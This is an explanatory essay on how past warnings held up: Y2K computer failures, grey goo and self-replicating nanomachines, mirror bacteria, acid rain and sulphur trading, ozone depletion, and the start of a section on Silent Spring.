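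The committee's list of failures is more useful than its judgment. The list has more than 250 entries from some 75 countries, according to the Deseret News article *Leap day arrives with few computer glitches worldwide*. The United States paid $50 million of Medicare claims a day late, about 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and cash registers at a chocolate shop in New York stopped for three hours. The committee found no serious disruption anywhere. It could not verify every incident or be sure that the date had caused it, and some failures came from the repairs. The Pentagon, for example, lost its ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty fix, according to Thomas.

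The true number of failures was certainly higher. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The Senate committee pointed out that neither companies nor governments had any reason to publicize their mistakes. In surveys before the deadline, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches. The public had heard about almost none of them. A blackout, unlike a wrong invoice, would have been impossible to hide. The unreported failures show that the fault was common and that people could usually fix it before outsiders noticed.

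The committee also reported that in late 1998 and early 1999, experts had projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail. After tests in the last quarter of 1999, the prediction fell to 0.001%. For 7 billion embedded systems, that lowers the expected number of failures from at least 140 million to about 70,000.

The rate was higher in some kinds of equipment. The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers and found that about 10% used dates and that 4% of those had a fault, or roughly three controllers (0.4% of the total). Both results came from tests before the deadline, so the quiet New Year could not have influenced them.

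### What the engineers saw

Many engineers who did the repairs are sure that they prevented a disaster. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said of telecommunications and finance that "their systems would simply have not functioned", as quoted in UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000). A manager at the telephone company Bell Atlantic, which spent close to $400 million, told Nextgov (1999) that its tests had found serious faults. Although these people knew the systems best, they also had the most reason to defend the spending.

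Thomas has both expertise and a stake in the question, since he led international Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte for several years and later audited the programme at Britain's air traffic control service. His best evidence comes from tests in which someone moved the clock forward on an unrepaired system. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out. At London's Millennium Dome, so many errors appeared at the simulated midnight that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. These tests don't show how well staff would have coped with such failures.

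His list of failures after midnight needs more caution. It begins with 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, for which he cites a news report no longer online. Records from the time contradict this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *All Nuclear Facilities in the United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000) states that all 103 operating American plants got through the date change safely. Officials quoted in EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* (2000) described glitches at seven or more reactors, all in support functions such as weather data.

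Two American reactors shut down unexpectedly in the 30 hours before midnight. Officials blamed a transformer for one shutdown. They blamed a turbine for the other, at Catawba in South Carolina, but the plant's operator was still investigating.

Other countries had similar results. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *No Immediate Y2K Implications for Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) says that every country with nuclear plants had confirmed that the date change caused no safety incident. One of the more alarming faults was at a Fukushima plant in Japan, where a screen showing the position of a reactor's control rods failed. Computerworld's *Computer problems hit three Japan nuclear plants* reports that operators got the positions from another computer until engineers reset the clock that afternoon.

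A European industry body cited by Modern Power Systems counted 16 computer glitches at nuclear plants worldwide: seven in the United States, five in Japan, and two each in Spain and Britain. Leaving out the two British glitches and adding one Ukrainian failure from the Senate list gives 15. Thomas's source may therefore have reported glitches as shutdowns.

A less famous error on his list did more harm. From January 2000, a computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

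### Fix on failure

Quiggin argues that most organisations should have waited for systems to break and then fixed them, a policy known as "fix on failure". He would have exempted the few systems that had to run without interruption. He points out that computers often broke down and that organisations already had ways of managing without them.

Quiggin also thinks the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year by then without serious trouble. Consultants at the Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

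That calculation overstates how certain we can be. A count of zero does not rule out a small risk, and many of the systems that passed their early tests had already been repaired. Accounting programs use future dates, so they were also weak evidence about machinery that uses only today's date. Costly failures also occurred in 1999. In the last days of December, British card terminals that checked dates four working days ahead began rejecting valid cards, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

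The hospital error shows another limit of the fix-on-failure policy, which works when a failure is obvious and reversible, as when a cash register breaks down, but not when a computer keeps producing plausible wrong answers.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentives. Waiting would have saved society money, but a manager who argued for it would have got little credit for the savings and carried most of the risk, since they would be blamed if anything broke. A manager who repaired everything ran almost no risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing happened. The threat of lawsuits strengthened these incentives, particularly in the United States, where Quiggin thought a claim against an organisation that had skipped the repairs and then broken down was virtually certain to succeed.

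Some evidence supports this. Thomas writes that by 1997 most audit firms had told clients to get their critical systems certified, and that some suppliers forced needless upgrades by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock. Anderson reports that one Cambridge department used the audit to ask for a new microwave oven.

Quiggin also thinks lawsuits help explain why the panic was confined to English-speaking countries. But the Senate committee noted that some analysts believed Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States, which the law in English-speaking countries would not easily explain. A decade earlier, the incentives had instead discouraged warnings. When Anderson's boss at the bank warned in the 1980s that the new software would fail, senior managers were furious, and he resigned.

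### Separate verdicts

The failure of business software counts as an averted disaster in the central systems of banks, telephone companies and other large organisations. The date arithmetic was certain to go wrong, tests confirmed that it did, and these organisations could not process millions of transactions on paper. Nobody knows how much damage the repairs prevented, because no large bank is known to have left its systems alone. The warning was exaggerated for small firms, as Anderson's audit suggested beforehand. Averting the disaster did not require the whole $100 billion, since much of it went on systems that staff could have reset or repaired in January.

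The warning about embedded chips was exaggerated. Some did fail, but the committee's figures imply that the early projections were at least 2,000 times too high.

The prediction of social collapse was unfounded. Many believers expected collapse despite the repairs, and they were wrong. Koskinen claimed instead that "the world as we knew it would end" without the work of the last two years. No country's experience tests this claim, because none was cut off from the repairs made elsewhere. But a collapse would have required chip failures on a scale that the tests ruled out, and people would have had to be unable to run a power station by hand or write a cheque. The only part of his claim that remains unresolved is whether many unrepaired banks would have failed at the same time.

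## Theory and calculation: grey goo and self-replicating machines

The best-known warning about a machine that does not exist concerns "grey goo", a swarm of microscopic robots that would copy themselves out of whatever they found, including, in the worst case, every living thing on Earth. Engineers could test the Y2K warning by setting a computer's clock forward, but with no such robots to test, scientists have had to calculate what they could do and argue about whether anyone could build them.

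The idea comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986) by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. He imagined "assemblers", devices far smaller than a cell that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exact positions until they bonded. An assembler with the right instructions could also build another assembler. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" of this kind could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, and that a laboratory accident might be enough to start it.

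Drexler thought engineers could work out much about self-replicating machines before anyone built one. Engineers usually fail to predict when a technology will arrive or what it will cost, as they did with the space shuttle, but the laws of physics already determine what is possible. A calculation can therefore test whether grey goo would behave as Drexler described, but it can't predict when grey goo might be built.

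### The doubling arithmetic

Drexler's replicator contained a billion atoms, a generous allowance, since he estimated that the parts would need fewer than 150 million. Its arm placed a million atoms per second, so making a copy took 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium needs in good conditions. Ten hours contain 36 such periods. If every machine makes one copy in each period, a single replicator becomes

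2^36 = 68,719,476,736

or about 69 billion. If they consisted mostly of carbon, they would weigh little more than a milligram altogether. But in less than a day, as Drexler wrote in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint, they would weigh a ton. Continuing the sum for another day gives a mass greater than the Earth's, which is impossible, so something must stop the doubling before then.

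Drexler said that assemblers would need materials, energy and instructions. His example replicator floated in a bottle of chemicals that supplied the materials and energy. A replicator in a forest would have to find its own fuel and raw materials and get rid of its waste heat.

It would also make copying errors, but even a high error rate could slow the growth without stopping it. If half of all new copies are defective, the population grows by 50% in each period instead of doubling, and after ten hours there are about 2 million working machines instead of 69 billion. The population still reaches 69 billion only seven hours later. Errors stop the growth only if the average replicator makes fewer than one working copy before it breaks down.

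### How fast could grey goo spread?

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first detailed attempt to quantify the other limits. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) uses "ecophagy" to mean the eating of an ecosystem. Freitas assumed a smaller and faster machine than Drexler's, with about 70 million atoms and a copying time of 100 seconds. It would be made largely of diamond-like carbon and would get the carbon from living things. With no other limits, one such machine and its copies could convert the world's biomass, about 5 × 10^15 kg, in under three hours.

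An accident at a single site could not do this, because the machines would have too far to travel. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would need nearly a month to cover the Earth. An attacker could cut that to about 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites at once.

Raw materials are a weaker constraint. The designs Freitas examined contained far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could slow copying by a factor of up to 41, though a different design might need less. The replicators would eat plants and animals but not the planet itself, because they need energy and ordinary rock contains almost no usable fuel.

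Waste heat turned out to be the most important limit. Freitas took from Drexler's later work an estimate that building a kilogram of product would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth can shed extra heat only by becoming warmer, so fast replicators would heat the whole planet. If the surface warms by 4 °C, it radiates roughly 10^16 more watts into space. For the last and largest round of copying, the calculation is approximately

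5 × 10^23 joules / 10^16 watts = 5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 20 months. A hotter Earth sheds heat faster, which allows a quicker finish.

| Rise in average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last round of copying |
|---|---|
| 4 °C | About 20 months |
| 19 °C | About 4 months |
| 39 °C | About 6 or 7 weeks |
| 92 °C | About 12 days |

Water boils at the last of these temperatures, and the replicators begin to lose the living material they feed on. Freitas thought that climate scientists would notice a rise of 4 °C at once. Replicators could avoid detection by working more slowly, but this would take many years, and plants would regrow some of what the replicators had eaten. If the figure of 100 megajoules is about right, Drexler's "matter of days" was a great exaggeration.

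That figure is the weakest part of the argument. Drexler had also calculated that near-perfect chemistry might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousand times less. The last round could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that came close, and that living plants, after billions of years of evolution, release about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix. This is a good reason to expect early replicators to release a lot of heat, but it does not set a physical limit on later ones.

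Some of his other scenarios are also less reassuring than his summary, in which he says that watchful authorities could detect every kind of attack early. In one, airborne machines take carbon from the atmosphere, run on sunlight and multiply until they block out the sun. They would dim sunlight by 1% after 1.85 days and block it completely after 2 days, leaving about three and a half hours to respond. Freitas suggested that better dust monitors could find them sooner, and that defensive robots launched from a million sites could sweep them up with fine nets. These robots, like the machines they would collect, are hypothetical. According to Freitas and Merkle, Bill Joy, a prominent critic of nanotechnology, objected that such a defence would itself be dangerous. They answered that attempts to block the research would fail, and would mainly delay the responsible groups who might develop defences.

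Freitas thought grey goo was very unlikely to arise purely by accident, because a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would take a long and deliberate effort to design. He still called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-foraging artificial replicators, along with satellite monitoring for unexplained hot spots.

### Drexler against Smalley

All these calculations assume that someone can build an assembler. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought nobody could. In 2001 he argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where a reaction happens, and that atoms would stick to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which he and Drexler argued about this.

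Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring together whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the natural machines that carry out reactions and build proteins in cells, also work without fingers.

Smalley used the comparison to pose a dilemma. If an assembler works like an enzyme, it needs water, and it cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. If it works without water, it needs a kind of chemistry that has eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler chose the dry alternative, describing factories in which conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together at the right angle and keep unwanted ones apart. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that Drexler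 had never shown that more than a few reactions would work reliably.

Neither man settled the question. Smalley gave good reasons to expect great difficulty, but a short list of known reactions does not prove that more cannot be found. Drexler said his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny, and The New Atlantis (2004), an American magazine about technology and society, agreed that no critic had sustained a scientific case against him. But the lack of a refutation does not show that a machine built to his design would work, and nobody has built one since.

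The debate mattered less to the question of grey goo than it seemed to at the time. If Smalley was right, diamond-like replicators could not exist, but his argument did not rule out water-based ones. He accepted that water-based machinery could do precise chemistry, and bacteria already use such machinery to copy themselves. Even if Drexler was right about factories fed with pure chemicals, that did not make grey goo likely, because a replicator in the wild would also have to process wood, leaves and bone.

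Both men also cared about how the alarm affected the public. Drexler accused Smalley of declaring assemblers impossible in order to protect research funding. Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," after reading 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible.

### Why the fear faded

For its first 14 years, grey goo was mainly a subject for enthusiasts. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought it to a much larger audience. Joy was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He wrote that one self-copying robot can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. He also argued that dangerous robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines might require only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required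 rare materials and large facilities.

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits Joy's essay with introducing many campaign groups to the subject. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a halt to all nanotechnology research until the safety questions were dealt with. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) then gave the public a story about swarming nanorobots.

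Prince Charles joined the debate in 2003. Prost (2006), in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies*, writes that Charles had been reading *Prey* and spoke of grey goo wiping out life on Earth. But in a newspaper article in July 2004, Charles wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. His concerns about nanotechnology were broader, but headlines had already attributed the more extreme claim to him, much as Meadows described the media inflating warnings.

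Drexler tried to end the scare that same summer. With Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, he published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarised the argument for a general audience. A desktop factory supplied with power, chemicals and instructions from outside would be simpler and more efficient than a free-living replicator. Drexler compared it to a machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a printer. Such factories could build more factories, so output could still grow exponentially, but a part that escaped could not feed itself. With no need for a foraging replicator, nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of designing one.

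This is a convincing answer to the fear of an industrial accident. It doesn't rule out someone building a replicator as a weapon, and Drexler did not claim that it did. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" but added that no physical law forbids it. He thought the main danger was what people would deliberately do with powerful technology. He also regretted the catchy name, and wrote that fewer people would have noticed the idea if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

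The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written jointly with the Royal Academy of Engineering, appeared a few weeks later. It discussed self-replicating robots only in an annex and called for urgent research into whether nanoparticles, the extremely small particles already used in some products, could harm health or the environment. Toxicologists could test these particles on cells and animals, and regulators could limit workers' exposure to them. According to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, particle safety was the one issue on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming. Environmentalists feared pollution, consumer groups feared cancer, and companies feared that public suspicion would ruin their market.

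Refutation only partly explains why the grey goo scare declined. Freitas had shown that the fastest versions were implausible with foreseeable chemistry, and Phoenix and Drexler had removed the main reason for expecting an accident, but nobody had shown that a dangerous replicator was impossible. A more important reason was probably that nobody built an assembler. With no prototypes and no near misses, journalists had nothing new to report. The shift in concern to nanoparticles also contributed, because it gave officials and campaigners a problem they could work on. By then, most people who called themselves nanotechnologists were making new materials and had no plans to build assemblers.

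The claim that ordinary manufacturing could set off grey goo by accident was exaggerated, but whether someone could build such a replicator on purpose remains unresolved. There is also little reason to call the disaster averted. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, issued safety guidelines for developers in 1999 and 2000, but no replicators existed for them to apply to. Drexler wrote that designers had begun dropping small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier because other designs worked better.

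### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, another kind of replicator that does not exist. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

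Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists feared that mirror bacteria could evade them and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. The group thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. It recommended that nobody try to make one or fund such work unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

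This warning has a stronger basis than Drexler's. Bacteria already exist, spread and kill, so nobody has to prove that a water-based replicator is possible. It also came from people with something to lose by giving it. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of its lead authors, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

The weakness of the warning about mirror life is that its most important steps are still inferences. Researchers have studied how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, but not to a living mirror organism. They also cannot be sure how well one would grow outside a laboratory, where much of the available food would have the wrong handedness. The scientists who issued the warning set out these uncertainties in a technical report of about 300 pages, but argued that nobody should try to settle them by experiment because the possible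 harm was too large and too hard to reverse.

The response to mirror life has been quicker than the response to grey goo. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss limits on the research, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Few people defend building a mirror bacterium, but researchers disagree about how early in the work restrictions should begin. Some mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make these without a living mirror cell. A ban only on creating mirror organisms would therefore sacrifice little, and by the cost-loss rule even a small probability of disaster could justify it. A ban on earlier steps could sacrifice more medical research, so it needs better evidence that those steps would bring researchers closer to creating a mirror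 organism.

If the restraint holds, nobody will make a mirror bacterium, and there will be no unprepared country to compare with the rest. Researchers could still strengthen or weaken the case by studying mirror molecules and immune responses, but they could not observe whether a mirror bacterium would cause the predicted disaster.

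## Environmental measurements: acid rain and the ozone layer

Acid rain, unlike mirror bacteria, already existed when scientists began warning about it in the late 1960s, so others could check their claims by testing water, counting fish and measuring tree rings.

Power stations, smelters and engines release sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which react in the air to form sulphuric and nitric acids. These acids come down in rain, snow and fog or as dry gas and particles. Clean rain has a pH of about 5.6. Acidity increases tenfold with each one-unit fall in pH, so rain with a pH of 4.6 is ten times as acidic.

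Efforts to clean up local air caused acid rain to fall further away. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, note that American electricity companies responded to the air standards of the 1970s by building more than 400 tall chimneys. These sent the sulphur so high that it came down as acid tens or hundreds of miles away.

The damage acid rain does depends on the soil and rock it falls on. Soils contain calcium, magnesium and potassium, which neutralise acid and feed plants. A deep soil over limestone has an almost unlimited supply, but a thin soil over granite has little, and the rock replaces it very slowly. Once the supply runs low, the acid dissolves aluminium from the soil instead. Aluminium makes it harder for roots to take up calcium, and it poisons fish when it washes into streams. A lake surrounded by such soil is poorly buffered, meaning it can neutralise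 little acid. It can lose its fish while a lake in limestone country stays healthy under the same rain.

### Dead lakes

The Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from distant sources was acidifying Scandinavia's lakes and killing their fish, and was probably harming its forests too. According to Roll-Hansen's *Ideological obstacles to scientific advice in politics* (2002), Norway began a large research project in 1972, mainly out of fear for its timber. Two botanists had calculated that forest growth might fall by up to 1.5% a year as acid washed nutrients out of the soil. At that rate, growth would be about a quarter lower after 20 years, a drop that should be obvious in tree rings. By 1980 the researchers had confirmed the damage to fish but had found no loss of forest growth.

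Britain, a major source of the sulphur, was not convinced. In 1976 its electricity board calculated that meeting Norway's demands would cost about £500,000 per fish saved, a figure that Roll-Hansen calls dubious. The Norwegian geologist Ivan Rosenqvist raised a more serious objection. He pointed out that farmers were grazing fewer animals and that spruce had spread over the old pastures, which also makes soil more acidic. Since land use and pollution had changed over the same period, their effects could not be separated using the trend in acidity alone. By 1980 most specialists had concluded that pollution mattered much more than land use. A later study by British and Norwegian scientists finally persuaded the British government, which had paid for it.

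Canadians and Americans disagreed about how many lakes were in danger. Riordan, an American official who took part in talks with Canada, explains in *Acid Deposition* that scientists from both countries accepted that sulphur had acidified a few hundred lakes. But researchers had mostly studied known trouble spots such as the Adirondack Mountains in New York. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from these to all the lakes in the region, and the Americans refused because soils varied too much from place to place.

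In 1980 the US Congress created a ten-year research programme, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP). Its annual budget grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987. From 1984 its researchers took a statistical sample of lakes in regions known to have many poorly buffered lakes. They also fed soil data from 145 watersheds into three computer models, and added acid to small areas of land to test the models' predictions.

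Reason's *No Pap* (1990) reported that only 4% of the sampled lakes were acidic and that pollution had caused most of the acidification. A small regional percentage can hide serious local damage. In the mid-1980s the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, cited state data suggesting that 400 to 500 Adirondack lakes could no longer support certain fish, although nobody knew how many of these losses were due to acid rain.

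The warning about lakes proved correct in southern Scandinavia and in the most sensitive parts of North America. Later measurements reported in NAPAP (1998) show that the water changed as pollution fell in Scotland's Galloway lakes, in lakes around Sudbury in Ontario, and in a stream at Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire. This is further evidence that pollution was the cause, because such changes would not be expected under Rosenqvist's theory.

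Recovery was only partial, however. When sulphate and nitrate in the water fell by 100 units, its capacity to neutralise acid usually rose by only 10 to 50. Most of the remaining change was matched by a fall in the calcium and other nutrients washing out of the soil. Less pollution slowed this loss but did not replace the nutrients that decades of acid had removed.

### Dying forests

Germany's alarm about *Waldsterben*, or forest death, grew rapidly after November 1981, when the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a cover saying the forest was dying. The soil chemist Bernhard Ulrich, one of the main scientific authorities behind the alarm, believed that acid was releasing aluminium in the soil, which poisoned the trees. Official figures seemed to show a catastrophe, with the share of West German forest with damage rising from 8% in 1982 to 34% in 1983 and 50% in 1984.

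Within a few years the authorities had set these figures aside because the methods behind them were poor. Surveyors had judged forest damage mainly by missing needles or leaves, which drought, frost, fungi, insects or old age can also cause. By 1986 they had methods reliable enough to compare one year with another, and from then on they found ups and downs but no approaching disaster. Norway's forests were healthier in the south, where the rain was more acidic, than in the colder north. Roll-Hansen also cites research suggesting that most European forests were growing faster, mainly because the nitrogen in the rain fertilised them.

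Journalists helped keep the alarm going. When Norwegian forest scientists held a press conference to say that their trees were in normal health, a television crew came but the station did not report it. Newspapers illustrated stories about distant pollution with pictures from the Erzgebirge, on the Czech-German border, where high concentrations of sulphur dioxide really had killed large areas of forest.

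West Germany dropped its opposition to international controls in 1982, and a 1985 agreement committed its signatories to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The argument that these measures saved the trees fits badly with Ulrich's own theory. Acidified soils take decades or longer to recover, so emission cuts in the 1980s could not have rescued forests already dying from poisoned soil. The claim that Europe's forests faced imminent death was exaggerated, although it was correct in places such as the Erzgebirge. It also helped to bring about the 1985 agreement, which was worth having for its benefits to fish and human health.

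In 1991 the American programme NAPAP concluded that acid rain was not a significant cause of poor forest health in North America, with the "possible and notable exception" of red spruce high in the northern Appalachians, as quoted in the Forest Encyclopedia. Its next major assessment, dated 1996 but published in 1998, removed most of the doubt about the spruce. Mountain trees are often in cloud, and cloud water is on average two to five times as concentrated as rain. NAPAP found that exposure to this acid made the needles less able to survive cold. Trees that lost needles winter after winter grew weaker, and many died in New York, Vermont and New Hampshire.

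The evidence for this was much stronger than a count of bare branches. Freezing injury rose in proportion to the dose of acid, and spruce in the southern Appalachians grew better when researchers gave them extra calcium. The Hubbard Brook Research Foundation reported that later work implicated acid rain in the decline of red spruce throughout the eastern United States and of sugar maples in parts of Pennsylvania. NAPAP expected the affected soils and forests to take decades to centuries to recover fully.

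### What the sceptics got right

Sceptics could cite many of NAPAP's early findings. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, and the writer Joseph Bast and his colleagues, argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to America's forests, crops, lakes or human health. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner instead classify acid rain as a real risk, citing the damage to mountain spruce.

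The sceptics were right that acid rain did not threaten American harvests. NAPAP found no regional loss of yield at the levels of acid rain in the United States, and the sulphur and nitrogen in the rain supplied some of the nutrients plants need. Ground-level ozone, a different pollutant, did more harm to crops.

The programme's own summary made its other findings easier to dismiss. Riordan writes that critics of the 1987 interim report complained that its executive summary differed in substance and tone from the scientific chapters. The summary emphasised that lakes, crops and forests were unlikely to change abruptly at current pollution levels. But this did not mean that soils could go on losing calcium for another fifty years without harm.

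### The sulphur market

In 1990 Congress required annual sulphur dioxide emissions to fall 10 million tons below their 1980 level. It let electricity companies decide how to achieve most of the cut. The government gave power plants a limited number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A plant that emitted less than its allocation could sell the spare allowances or save them for later, and one that emitted more had to buy more or pay a fine of $2,000 a ton.

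Suppose two plants must together cut 10,000 tons, and each ton costs $100 to remove at the first plant and $400 at the second. If each plant cuts 5,000 tons, the total cost is $2.5 million. If the first makes the whole cut and sells allowances to the second, the same total reduction costs $1 million.

The first phase began in 1995 with 263 of the dirtiest generating units, and the second began in 2000 and covered about 3,200. Schmalensee and Stavins report that power-plant emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal-fired generation grew by 25%. Emissions reached the long-term target of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million by 2010.

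The law caused only part of the fall. Railway deregulation had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana, so some plants would have polluted less anyway. By 1995 the units in the first phase were emitting 5.6 million tons less than in 1980, but NAPAP estimated in its 1998 report that the law accounted for about 3.9 million tons of reductions that year.

Opponents had warned that controls would cost as much as $4 billion a year, and in 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency gave the same figure for 2010. Later estimates of the actual annual cost range from $0.5 billion to $2 billion, so the opponents' warning was exaggerated too. Forecasts for the first year, which ranged from $573 million to about $1.3 billion, were more accurate. The actual cost that year was about $726 million. The long-range forecasts were too high partly because analysts did not foresee how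 cheap low-sulphur coal would become, or that the cost of scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gases, would fall by about 40%.

The benefits were a bigger surprise. When Congress passed the law, some economists expected its benefits to roughly equal its costs. Later studies put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, and more than 95% of that came from better human health. Sulphur dioxide forms fine sulphate particles that people inhale, and the evidence that such particles kill grew rapidly during the 1990s. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the government did the right thing for the wrong reason, since its main aim had been to protect lakes and forests. The ecological benefits alone were probably worth less than the cost of the programme, though at least one study found otherwise.

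Researchers calculate these totals by using a dose-response model to estimate how many deaths the cleaner air prevented, then multiplying by a dollar value for each life. At $6 million a life, for example, 10,000 fewer deaths a year would be worth $60 billion. The number of deaths or the value per life could be far off, but even a tenth of the estimated benefit would exceed the highest estimate of the cost. The claim that this pollution harmed people was correct, although the danger came from particles in the air and had little to do with acid in the rain.

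### The ozone layer

Ozone near the ground damages crops and lungs, but high in the atmosphere it shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which then reacts with ozone in two steps:

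Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone over Antarctica each spring. The claim that CFCs destroy ozone proved correct, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase them out.

The harm the treaty prevented is harder to measure. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so there is no untreated country to compare with the rest, as there partly was for Y2K. *What would have happened to the ozone layer…?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used a computer model of the atmosphere to simulate a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3% a year.

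In this "world avoided", 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The loss speeds up because the upper atmosphere absorbs less sunlight when it has less ozone, so it cools, and the cold allows the fast reactions seen over Antarctica to occur elsewhere. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then almost disappears within five years. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer. In the real world, measured losses over most of the globe have stayed at a few per cent.

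Scientists can test much of such a model even though the world it simulates never existed. They can measure its chemical reactions in a laboratory. They can also run it with actual CFC emissions and check whether it reproduces the ozone levels and temperatures that satellites and ground stations recorded, including the timing and depth of the Antarctic ozone hole. Its most dramatic prediction, the collapse of ozone over the tropics, relies on reactions that scientists have observed at the pole, though never on that scale.

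Atmospheric measurements cannot check the assumption that production would have grown by 3% a year. At that rate, output doubles about every 23 years and would have reached roughly ten times its 1987 level by 2065. It is hard to believe that governments would have watched two thirds of the ozone disappear without acting, so the 2065 figure shows the danger of never responding rather than what would have happened if the 1987 negotiations had failed. The 2020 figure depends less on compound growth, because even level production would have kept adding CFCs to the air faster than they broke down.

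Severe worldwide ozone loss therefore counts as an averted disaster, and the critic quoted in Marginal Revolution was wrong to treat its absence as evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. CFCs last so long that the Antarctic hole still opens every spring, and scientists do not expect the ozone there to recover until about the 2060s.

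## Animal tests and population studies: pesticides, power lines and mobile phones

Doctors cannot tell from a tumour whether a pesticide or a mobile phone caused it, whereas chemists could measure the chlorine that was destroying ozone. About four in ten Americans develop cancer at some point, and most tumours take years or decades to appear. Scientists therefore test warnings about cancer by giving animals large doses of the suspected cause or by comparing groups of people. Both methods can detect large risks but have trouble with small ones.

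### Three claims in *Silent Spring*

The American biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962, when farmers and town councils were spraying DDT and other new insecticides from trucks and aeroplanes. She argued that these chemicals were killing wildlife, especially birds, and could give people cancer. She also argued that insects were becoming resistant to them.

In her opening chapter, Carson imagines a town where no birds sing, and she later describes robins dying after towns sprayed their elm trees. Those local deaths were real, but robins remained common. The sociologist Mazur (1996) judged in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* that Carson was wrong to expect robins to die out, but that overuse of DDT did hurt some bird populations, particularly birds of prey.

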